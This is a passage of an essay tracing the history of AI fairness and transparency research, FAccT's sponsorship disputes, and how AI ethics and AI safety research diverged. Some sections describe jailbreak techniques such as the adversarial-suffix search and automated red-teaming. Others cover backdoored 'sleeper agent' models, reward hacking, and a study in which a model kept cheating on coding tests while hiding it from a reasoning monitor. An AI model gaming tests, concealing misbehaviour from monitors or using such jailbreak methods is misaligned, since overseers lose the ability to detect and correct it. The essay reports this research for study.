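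In February 2018 the organisers brought much of this together in a separate conference called FAT*, where the asterisk stood for any of the endings of the workshops' names. It met for two days at New York University's law school. The conference, now called FAccT, announced over 450 attendees, 17 reviewed papers and 6 tutorials in its press release. Several speakers from the 2014 workshop helped run it, including Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, who had audited Google's adverts, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman.

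The committee gave one of its two prizes to Menon and Williamson for a paper calculating how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair. It gave the other to Chouldechova and three colleagues for a study of a tool that helped staff of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate.

In *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, the researcher Sebastian Benthall, who attended the conference, thought that the mathematics was crowding out politics. He noticed that few papers criticised large technology companies directly and that many examined software used by local governments. He also described a disagreement over *Gender Shades*, whose authors proudly reported that companies had improved their face analysis after the audit. Some listeners considered this a victory, but others did not want surveillance technology to work better on anyone, and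 measuring error rates cannot settle that disagreement. Benthall attributed the lack of direct criticism of companies to their power. Another possible explanation is that public records laws apply to governments but not to companies such as Google.

The conference joined the ACM, the main professional society for computing, in 2019, and changed its name to FAccT just after the 2020 meeting. Laufer and his colleagues found that 69% of the papers from its first four years dealt with fairness, compared with 26% each for transparency and accountability. Most of the fairness papers were about differences in outcomes between groups, and few were about fair procedure. The accountability papers mostly proposed audit tools and industry standards and contained little about regulation.

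Laufer and his colleagues also surveyed 60 members, who were divided about what the conference was for. Some complained of contempt for engineers, while others complained about technical papers that improved systems nobody should use. One described a split between people who accept gradual progress and people who think only revolutionary progress counts. Only 6.5% of those invited replied, so the survey is better evidence of what the disagreements were than of how many people held each view.

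The conference has since grown. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) counted 416 papers for the first five years. FAccT (2026) received 985 submissions, up from 812 in 2025, and accepted 325. The largest share, 115 papers, was mainly about evaluation, and 78 were about people's experiences with AI systems. Only 32 were mainly about developing and deploying systems, about as many as on law and policy. The categories differ from Laufer's, but the corrections and training methods that filled the early workshops no longer seem to dominate.

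### How small the subject was in mainstream AI

Growth at a specialised conference is weak evidence of growth in the rest of the field. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading AI, robotics and computing venues for 28 terms, such as "ethics", "accountability", "privacy", "moral" and "unemployment". They removed matches unrelated to ethics. These are the results for the four main AI conferences, up to 2017.

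| Conference | Papers | Matches in all years | Matches in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 7,179 | 55 | 8 |
| IJCAI | 7,723 | 40 | 9 |
| NIPS | 6,509 | 16 | 3 |
| ICML | 3,568 | 7 | 3 |

That makes 118 matches in about 25,000 papers, or roughly one in 200. NIPS had only three matches in 2017, even though it had hosted the FAT/ML workshop three years earlier.

A paper's title is only a rough guide to its subject, so Prates and his colleagues checked whether using titles distorted their comparison of ethics terms with ordinary technical terms. When an ethics term appeared in an abstract, it also appeared in the title 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for technical terms. Counting titles should therefore make ethics look slightly more common, relative to other subjects, than it was.

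A more serious weakness is that the list of terms includes "security" and "fooling" but omits "fairness", "transparency", "interpretability" and "trust". It therefore misses *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and the paper on removing gender from word vectors, both from NIPS 2016, and *Counterfactual Fairness* from NIPS 2017. The true numbers must be higher, but even ten times the 2017 figure for NIPS would be only about 4% of that year's papers. Prates and his colleagues acknowledged that researchers also discussed ethics at workshops, but complained that it rarely reached the main programme.

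### Who paid for the research

Public science agencies supported some of the groups. The US National Science Foundation funded a Council for Big Data, Ethics and Society, which Crawford helped to lead, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kate Crawford*. In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council paid for Singh's fellowship. Defence money went mainly to explanation methods, through DARPA's programme. (The Future of Life Institute's grants of the same period went to AI safety.)

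Foundations were especially important to the new institutes. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reports that the MacArthur Foundation gave Data & Society $1.2 million in two grants, and that Gates, Omidyar and Ford also contributed. The Sloan Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* records a grant for a workshop on the social, cultural and ethical dimensions of big data. InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, a profile hostile to the institute's politics, says that the institute began with a gift from Microsoft and that its yearly revenue had reached about $6.5 million by 2020.

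Companies funded the work in several ways. Microsoft employed Wallach, Crawford and boyd. In September 2018 Google invited about 30 academics to meet 30 of its staff at its two-day *Fairness in ML Workshop*. Google and Facebook helped fund the first FAT*, along with a software firm, the MacArthur Foundation and a fund for AI ethics and governance. In 2016 the largest technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit meant to bring them together with civil society. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying that the partnership had not changed the companies' behaviour and that civil society's role in it was shrinking.

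### The dispute over corporate sponsorship

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries' money buys a responsible public image and influences which questions researchers ask. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for studies of heredity and cancer, and their lawyers then cited the results as evidence that the link between smoking and cancer was uncertain. Such studies could be sound, so checking each paper for errors would not have revealed the problem.

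In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) made a similar case against FAccT. The conference's 2019 sponsors included DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify, Twitter and several foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms in 2022, and nobody from a civil rights or activist group sat on its executive committee.

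Their main example was an audit of Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with games resembling IQ tests and compares the applicants' scores with those of an employer's successful staff. The audit appeared at FAccT in 2021. Pymetrics paid the university team, agreed the scope with them and supplied four of the paper's eight authors, including its own chief executive. The audit found that the software satisfied the four-fifths rule, and Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited". The lead researcher was on FAccT's executive committee at the time.

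The researchers disclosed these arrangements in the published paper. The arrangements gave them access to source code that companies normally keep secret. But Young and her colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. If they are right, readers see only the favourable audits, and disclosing the arrangements does not correct for that.

Corporate employment did not prevent all criticism. Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades*, which she co-wrote, exposed errors in a Microsoft product. She later moved to Google, where she led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Google dismissed Gebru in late 2020 after a conflict over a paper critical of large language models, and dismissed Mitchell about three months later. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit* quotes Google as saying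 that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and removed confidential documents.

A little over a week after Mitchell's dismissal, FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reports that the executive committee decided the sponsorship was not in the conference's best interests. Young and her colleagues still list DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, among that year's sponsors. In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, condemned the dismissals and questioned whether they could keep taking Google's money.

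Young and her colleagues wanted a public register of research funding, and more activists and more open disagreement at the FAccT conference. Some of the members Laufer surveyed wanted to limit corporate researchers' role in running the conference, while others hoped to find a way for industry to contribute. FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures in 2022.

In 2025, Dudy and her colleagues ran an online poll in which 128 people voted on statements about the conference, and there was still no consensus on how much corporate money or presence was acceptable. Only 3% of voters agreed with a proposal to reduce the need for sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, while 72% disagreed. Most voters also wanted lower prices for people from poorer countries, which would make it even harder to do without sponsors.

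## What AI safety shared with the three agendas

In January 2015, a month after the first FAT/ML workshop, another group of researchers called for work on AI safety in an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They wanted AI systems to "do what we want them to do". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, published the letter. More than 8,000 people signed it, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the founders of DeepMind, and Adrian Weller, who later listed eight kinds of transparency.

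### The research priorities

The details were in a longer article with the same title. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divided the technical work into four parts:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: making sure that a system that meets its requirements does not behave badly anyway.
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
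- Control: letting people correct the system once it is running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrated a validity problem with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own dirt container, it does best by repeatedly tipping the dirt onto the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor, but verification would not catch this mistake because it only checks whether the robot meets the requirement it was given.

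Russell and his co-authors also considered systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They argued that the chance of this need not be high to justify modest spending on precautions, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. One worry was that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish its task. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible". *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer list for people applying for grants, added topics such as detecting whether an AI system intends to deceive.

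The article barely discussed fairness or transparency. Its section on law and ethics covered liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics. The closest it came to fairness was a remark that automation might widen income gaps along lines of race, class and gender. It did not discuss software that treats one group worse than another, although the White House had made this a main finding the year before. It mentioned transparency only when discussing autonomous weapons.

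### The grants of 2015

Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research along these lines, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects to share about $7 million. According to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers had requested $105 million. The projects summarized in the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, overlapped a good deal with research on explanation and robustness.

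| Recipient | Project | Related topic |
|---|---|---|
| Manuela Veloso | Service robots that explain their choices to people | Explanation |
| Thomas Dietterich | Systems that notice unexpected situations, act cautiously and ask for help | Unfamiliar inputs |
| Brian Ziebart | Predictions that become less confident as cases differ more from past experience | Distribution shift |
| Fuxin Li | Confidence estimates for deep networks that tiny changes to an image can fool | Calibration and adversarial examples |
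| Benjamin Rubinstein | Tools for finding how an attacker could manipulate a learning system | Adversarial examples |
| André Platzer | Proofs about cars, aircraft and robots that use AI | Formal verification |

Dietterich's project had both words in its title, "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation" (Etopia News, 2015). But none of the 37 projects was about discrimination between groups. Weller's own grant was for studying AI agents that police other AI agents. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a planned Oxford-Cambridge centre on long-term AI policy.

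The fields may have influenced each other less than the overlap suggests. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that had contributed $1,186,000 to the programme, reviewed it in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Its staff had become more concerned that some applicants might describe their work as safety research but do what they would have done anyway. They also thought that DARPA's explainable AI programme might be related to the publicity around the grants, but had no evidence that one had led to the other.

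### Accidents and the boundary of AI safety

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the field a narrower definition in a paper. One of them, Dario Amodei, had helped to review the institute's grant proposals. Another, Chris Olah, announced the paper on Google's research blog. In that post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of safety had been hypothetical and speculative, and that the group wanted to ground it in real machine learning research.

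The paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It illustrates five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that way is quicker.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
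- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask someone about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distribution shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists fairness, transparency, privacy, security, abuse and policy near its end as related problems, with one line on each. Amodei and his colleagues expected a "fruitful intersection" between these problems and their own topics but did not describe it.

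"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer had an aim in mind, even an informal one, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. This definition includes many cases of unfair software, such as a hiring program that was meant to find good workers but rejected women instead. Fairness fell outside the paper's scope mainly because the paper focused on agents, systems that take actions of their own. It argued that a system which only makes recommendations usually has "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Many fairness researchers would have disagreed, since COMPAS also only makes recommendations.

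Safety researchers later worked on problems similar to those in each of the three agendas. This could be because researchers moved from those agendas into safety, because safety researchers borrowed methods from them, or only because both groups asked similar questions.

### From visualization to mechanistic interpretability

The link is clearest for transparency, partly because of Olah himself. Before and after *Concrete Problems*, he worked on pictures of what neural networks had learned. Saliency maps show which pixels mattered for one decision, whereas his method, feature visualization, shows what a single unit inside the network responds to. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to find

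x* = argmax over x of a(x),

where a(x) is how strongly the unit responds to image x. The result might be a picture full of curves or dog snouts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces what followed. In 2020 Olah and others proposed that networks consist of meaningful features joined into "circuits", small algorithms that a person can understand. Researchers then looked for circuits in language models. One of the best known involves induction heads, components that find the last place the current word appeared in a text and predict the word that came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the model has just read "Mrs", the induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway".

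Individual units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these. If x is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here b is a constant, each d is a learned direction that represents a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training the autoencoder minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the f values, so most f values are zero for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one idea, such as a city or a kind of programming error. By mid-2024 researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters. They can test a feature by turning it up or down and watching how the output changes, whereas LIME and SHAP alter only the inputs.

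Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this difference part of their definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe causes, and be falsifiable. LIME would not qualify, because the simple model it fits can match the original's outputs without sharing any of its internal steps.

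Other researchers see more repetition. Barez and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders build on work from the 1990s, and that the search for circuits resembles efforts in that decade to extract simple rules from recurrent networks. Language researchers had also studied the insides of networks for years with probes, small classifiers that test whether information such as a word's part of speech can be recovered from a layer's activity. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), they formed a separate community from the mechanistic researchers and were at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work. Many people now count probing as part of mechanistic interpretability, although it is older.

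Researchers can also repeat some of the old mistakes. A probe may find information that the model never uses, much as some saliency maps outlined a bird whether or not the network had learned anything about birds. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can produce different features, just as LIME's explanations can vary from run to run. Being able to intervene inside the model is a real advance on the earlier methods, but researchers still need sanity checks.

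People and some methods carried over, but the purpose changed. Lawyers and auditors wanted to know why a particular person had been refused, which a sparse autoencoder is poorly suited to explain. Safety researchers want to know whether a model has learned something dangerous that its behaviour does not reveal. Barez and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for this, and warn that a partial or mistaken explanation could create false confidence. Some researchers still aim for a complete account of how models work, while others now judge each method by whether it helps with a specific safety task.

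Research on AI ethics and AI safety still uses some different tools. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Papers in both sets used saliency maps and counterfactual explanations, but circuit analysis appeared almost only in the safety papers.

### From altered images to attacks on language models

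Safety researchers adopted some of the work on robustness very early. Distribution shift was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and Ian Goodfellow, who devised the fast gradient sign method, gave feedback on a draft. Adversarial examples were less central to the field. *Concrete Problems* listed them under security, as a topic related to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a January 2017 map of the field, also listed them under security but counted them as part of safety research.

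Language models made adversarial examples much more important. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets round the refusal. In red-teaming, a term from military exercises and computer security, testers play the attacker so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Perez and colleagues automated red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive answers.

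Zou and colleagues came closer to the original image attacks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They added a string of text to a harmful request and searched for the string that maximised

P(the reply begins "Sure, here is…" | request + string).

Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the program used the gradient only to suggest promising replacements, tried many of them, kept the best, and repeated the process. The resulting strings mostly looked like gibberish. As with images, strings found on models with public weights often worked on commercial models that the attackers could not inspect. One of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, had helped to break the image defences of 2018, so both people and methods carried over in this case.

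The mathematical definition of the problem did not carry over from image attacks to jailbreaks. An image attack had a fixed limit, such as 8 steps of brightness per pixel, and the correct label stayed the same within it. This gave researchers a clear score and sometimes allowed a proof. A jailbreak can be any text, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. A question about poisons may come from a murderer or a worried parent. Red-teaming can therefore find faults, but a clean result is weak evidence that none are left.

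A model might also behave well only during the tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, the most durable defence for images, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. The experiment shows that a developer could train against every failure the testers find and still miss one. It does not show that such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers planted the fault. Barez and colleagues cite the study as a reason to look inside models as well as test them.

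### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Fairness is supposedly linked to safety because biased software often pursues the wrong target. The best example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, which automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

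The software predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Suppose, for example, that each illness leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses but a Black patient needs five.

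An audit that checked whether the scores predicted cost accurately for each race would have found little wrong, because the fault was in choosing cost as the outcome to predict. When Obermeyer and his colleagues trained a model to predict chronic illnesses instead, the share of Black patients in the top 3% of scores rose from 14% to 27%. They also worked with the software's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. In a national dataset, using this target reduced the excess illness of Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%.

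As with the robot vacuum cleaner, the designers chose an easier substitute for a goal that was hard to measure. They used cost in place of health, just as the vacuum cleaner's designers used dirt collected in place of a clean floor. Both systems then did well on the substitute.

But the gap between the substitute and the real aim arose differently. Black patients already cost less to treat before the health software was used, so researchers could find the problem in the hospital's records by comparing cost with illness. The vacuum cleaner creates the gap through its own actions. Before it learns to empty its container, the amount of dirt it collects may be an excellent measure of how clean the floor is, and no study of past records would reveal the problem. A more capable robot is also more likely to discover that it can empty the container, whereas a more accurate cost prediction would have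 left the hospital's problem roughly as it was.

In this case the two fields shared only the question, and probably neither took it from the other. Russell and his co-authors took the vacuum cleaner example from a 2010 textbook, published nine years before the health study. In fairness research, Barocas and Selbst had warned in 2016 that the choice of what to predict can itself discriminate. Sendhil Mullainathan, a member of Obermeyer's team, had worked on the résumé experiment and the theorem about risk scores. Equalized odds and the other formal definitions of fairness are little help against reward hacking, because they compare groups and a bad objective can harm everyone equally.

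The fields have since moved closer on the choice of target. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe modelling and learning human values as perhaps the most striking overlap in the fields' methods. Developers now train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, so they have to decide whose judgements to use. Fairness researchers had long asked the same question about labels.

### Agents, oversight and catastrophic risk

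Safety researchers also studied problems that had almost no counterpart in the three agendas. Most of the systems in those agendas scored a case and left the next step to someone else. An agent takes a series of actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. This makes even a simple instruction such as "don't break anything" hard to write down. *Concrete Problems* considers penalising the agent by

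d(sₜ, s₀),

the distance between the present state of the world and the state at the start. An agent with this penalty would resist all change, including changes that other people make. A better penalty compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But "nothing" needs a definition too, since a robot carrying a heavy box should not suddenly let go.

AI safety also added the problem of oversight. ProPublica could check COMPAS's predictions against arrest records, though the records were imperfect. Safety researchers asked how to oversee a system when checking each answer takes too much time or money, or when the system understands the task better than its overseer. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had a 2015 grant to study systems that act as a human operator would have wanted if consulted. He noted that operators would need help in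 areas too complex for them to reason about unaided.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether a weaker model could help monitor a stronger one. The stronger model, which they were training to write code, had learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. The weaker model caught much of this by reading the stronger model's written reasoning. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it often kept cheating and evaded the monitor by no longer mentioning it.

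The last addition was catastrophic risk. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, only the safety papers use words for it or raise concerns such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. *Concrete Problems* mostly avoided extreme scenarios because discussion of them tended to be speculative and imprecise, but Russell and his co-authors had included the loss of human control among their long-term priorities. Such a catastrophe has never happened, so safety researchers have no records to use as evidence and have to rely more on theoretical arguments, simplified models and faults they have planted themselves.

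## The separation of AI ethics and AI safety

The shortage of records made AI safety easy to dismiss as speculation, and several prominent people did. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The next year Kate Crawford, who later co-founded AI Now, wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that such worry was "a distraction from the very real problems" of racism and sexism in software that sorts people. In the introduction to *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described watching four White House symposia on AI that summer. Many speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then turned to their own research on control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter for advanced AI too.

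### From near term and long term to ethics and safety

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. Some futurists wanted to build a machine with general intelligence. Others argued from ethics that if all lives matter equally, future lives do too, and there may be far more of them than present ones. On this view, even an unlikely threat to humanity's survival outweighs almost everything else. Baum noted the irony that the same principle of equality leads other people to oppose racial bias.

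The presentists also had mixed motives. Crawford cared about discrimination. According to Baum, most AI researchers preferred systems they could build and test, and some feared that working on human-level machines would hurt their reputations, because earlier researchers had wrongly predicted that such machines would come soon. The dispute put Crawford on the same side as Ng, who worked for the kind of company she criticised, so it did not yet divide ethics from safety.

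Some of the dispute rested on a misunderstanding. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against alarm about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was answering, had not assumed it would come soon. The two men's actual disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk in advance.

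Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to replace the single line from near to long term with four questions:

- How advanced are the AI systems in question?
- How far in the future are their effects?
- How certain are those effects?
- How extreme are they?

An AI system already in use can have distant effects. For example, a credit-scoring system could keep families poor for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers neglected such cases, and they mostly chose to work on them themselves.

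Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that researchers on present harms and researchers on long-term risks had reasons to take each other seriously. Policies and collaborations formed around present systems could affect how people handle later ones, and researchers on present harms could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those studying long-term risks.

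### "Stochastic Parrots" and the pause letter

The ethics side's best-known paper on language models was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared at FAccT in 2021. The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth researcher argued that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. They warned about the energy used in training and about models repeating the prejudices in internet text. They recommended that developers choose and document their data carefully instead of collecting as much as possible. According to Fortune (2023), the paper contributed to Gebru's dismissal from Google.

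In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the paper to support a different cause. In an open letter, the institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed it within days.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, objected to the letter. It said that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do, and it called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. It agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (DAIR, 2023). Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts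 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter asserted priorities that benefit the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) list many ethics researchers who attacked the letter and the statement, including Gebru, Bender, AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker, and Deborah Raji, who had repeated the *Gender Shades* audit.

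### What each side argues

The main argument from the AI ethics side is that attention, money and political effort are limited, and that concern about extinction diverts them from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until a speculative danger is gone.

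The evidence that AI safety has crowded out ethics research is mixed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that the number of ethics papers at ten AI conferences rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while their share of all papers stayed at roughly 5 to 7%. Ethics research therefore grew alongside safety research, although it might have grown faster without the competition.

The argument is stronger for company policy. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous model abilities that would require extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that in most of them discrimination does not trigger safeguards. The exceptions they name are NVIDIA, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the Canadian company Cohere.

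People on the safety side complain in turn that ethics recommendations are too general to implement. An engineer asked for "justice" or "inclusivity" still has to choose a dataset, a training objective and a threshold. The complaint is true of many lists of principles, but not of equalized odds or model cards, which specify what a developer should calculate or report. Some recommendations are specific but are not meant for engineers. For example, a court has to carry out "Do not jail people on the basis of this score". Safety researchers have the same difficulty with their own aims, since nobody has a formula for making AI systems "do what we want them to do".

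The most forceful argument for putting safety first is the scale of the possible harm. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton said that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The argument attracts people because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

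But the result depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. At one in a billion, the same calculation gives eight expected deaths. The size of a danger also does not determine how much one more researcher could reduce it, the question on which Etzioni and Bostrom had disagreed. And people whom courts wrongly jail are harmed whether or not extinction ever comes.

Silva and Oduro object to the way the argument defines a catastrophe. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that Western thought has treated the well-being of a white elite as the well-being of all humanity, and that AI safety researchers therefore count harm to Black people as mere bias. This is a good objection, because slavery and colonialism were catastrophes by any ordinary standard. They also cite Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics movement.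 That point is weaker, since the history of a movement is not evidence about whether a future AI system would resist being switched off.

A more conciliatory argument is that the same research serves both sides. In the interview that Conn introduced, Dario Amodei told Baum that Google's photo app had suffered from distribution shift when it labelled Black people "gorillas". He thought its training photographs had mostly shown white people, and that it should have detected the unfamiliar input and lowered its confidence. On this account, one technical advance would have prevented an insult to Black users and would make a more powerful system safer. Amodei preferred problems that researchers could test immediately, and hoped that solving them would help with the longer-term ones. Even Etzioni praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

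However, shared methods do not always help both sides. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align a model with human values, harm speakers of African American English. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A developer who fixes a safety problem can therefore create a fairness problem, so the two groups seem to have good reason to check each other's work.

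### Three studies of the published research

Three studies measured the separation in different ways.

| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,442 on safety or ethics | 3,555 on safety or ethics | 69,290 on all AI subjects |
| Years | 2020 to 2025 | Ethics papers from 2018; all up to July 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Sources | Twelve conferences | Two ethics conferences, and safety papers from an earlier collection and 35 laboratories and researchers | Main programmes of ten conferences |
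| Question | Who writes papers with whom? | Does a paper engage with the other field? | How much research is there on each subject? |
| Main result | 83.1% of co-author ties are within one camp | 95.4% of papers do not engage | Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers; ethics was at 6.0% in 2025 |

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. An author whose papers contained only safety terms counted as a safety researcher, and likewise for ethics. Their network links coauthors and includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

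The figure of 83.1% needs some care. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2%. For each tie between the camps, this implies about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics, and

(2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%.

The calculation works only if each author belongs to one camp, but 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left these authors out or assigned each of them to a camp. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two camps.

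The gap looks smaller by another of their measures, the share of researcher pairs that a chain of at most five co-author links can connect. That share is 16.9% for pairs with one person from each camp but only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. The cross-camp share is still below the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random. Co-authorship misses people who read and use the other side's work without writing papers with that side.

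Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the texts instead. A language model gave each paper a score from 1 to 4 for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions, and another for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Papers with low scores on both counted as disengaged. Many of these still mention the other field in passing, since 25% of all ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to it somewhere. Some disengagement is also due to specialisation, because a paper on training a fair classifier faster has little reason to discuss loss of control.

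Only 163 AI ethics and AI safety papers engaged further with the other field. Of these, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of those 32. The papers that engaged most with the other field often dealt with whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 connecting papers studied resistance to adversarial attacks, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers.

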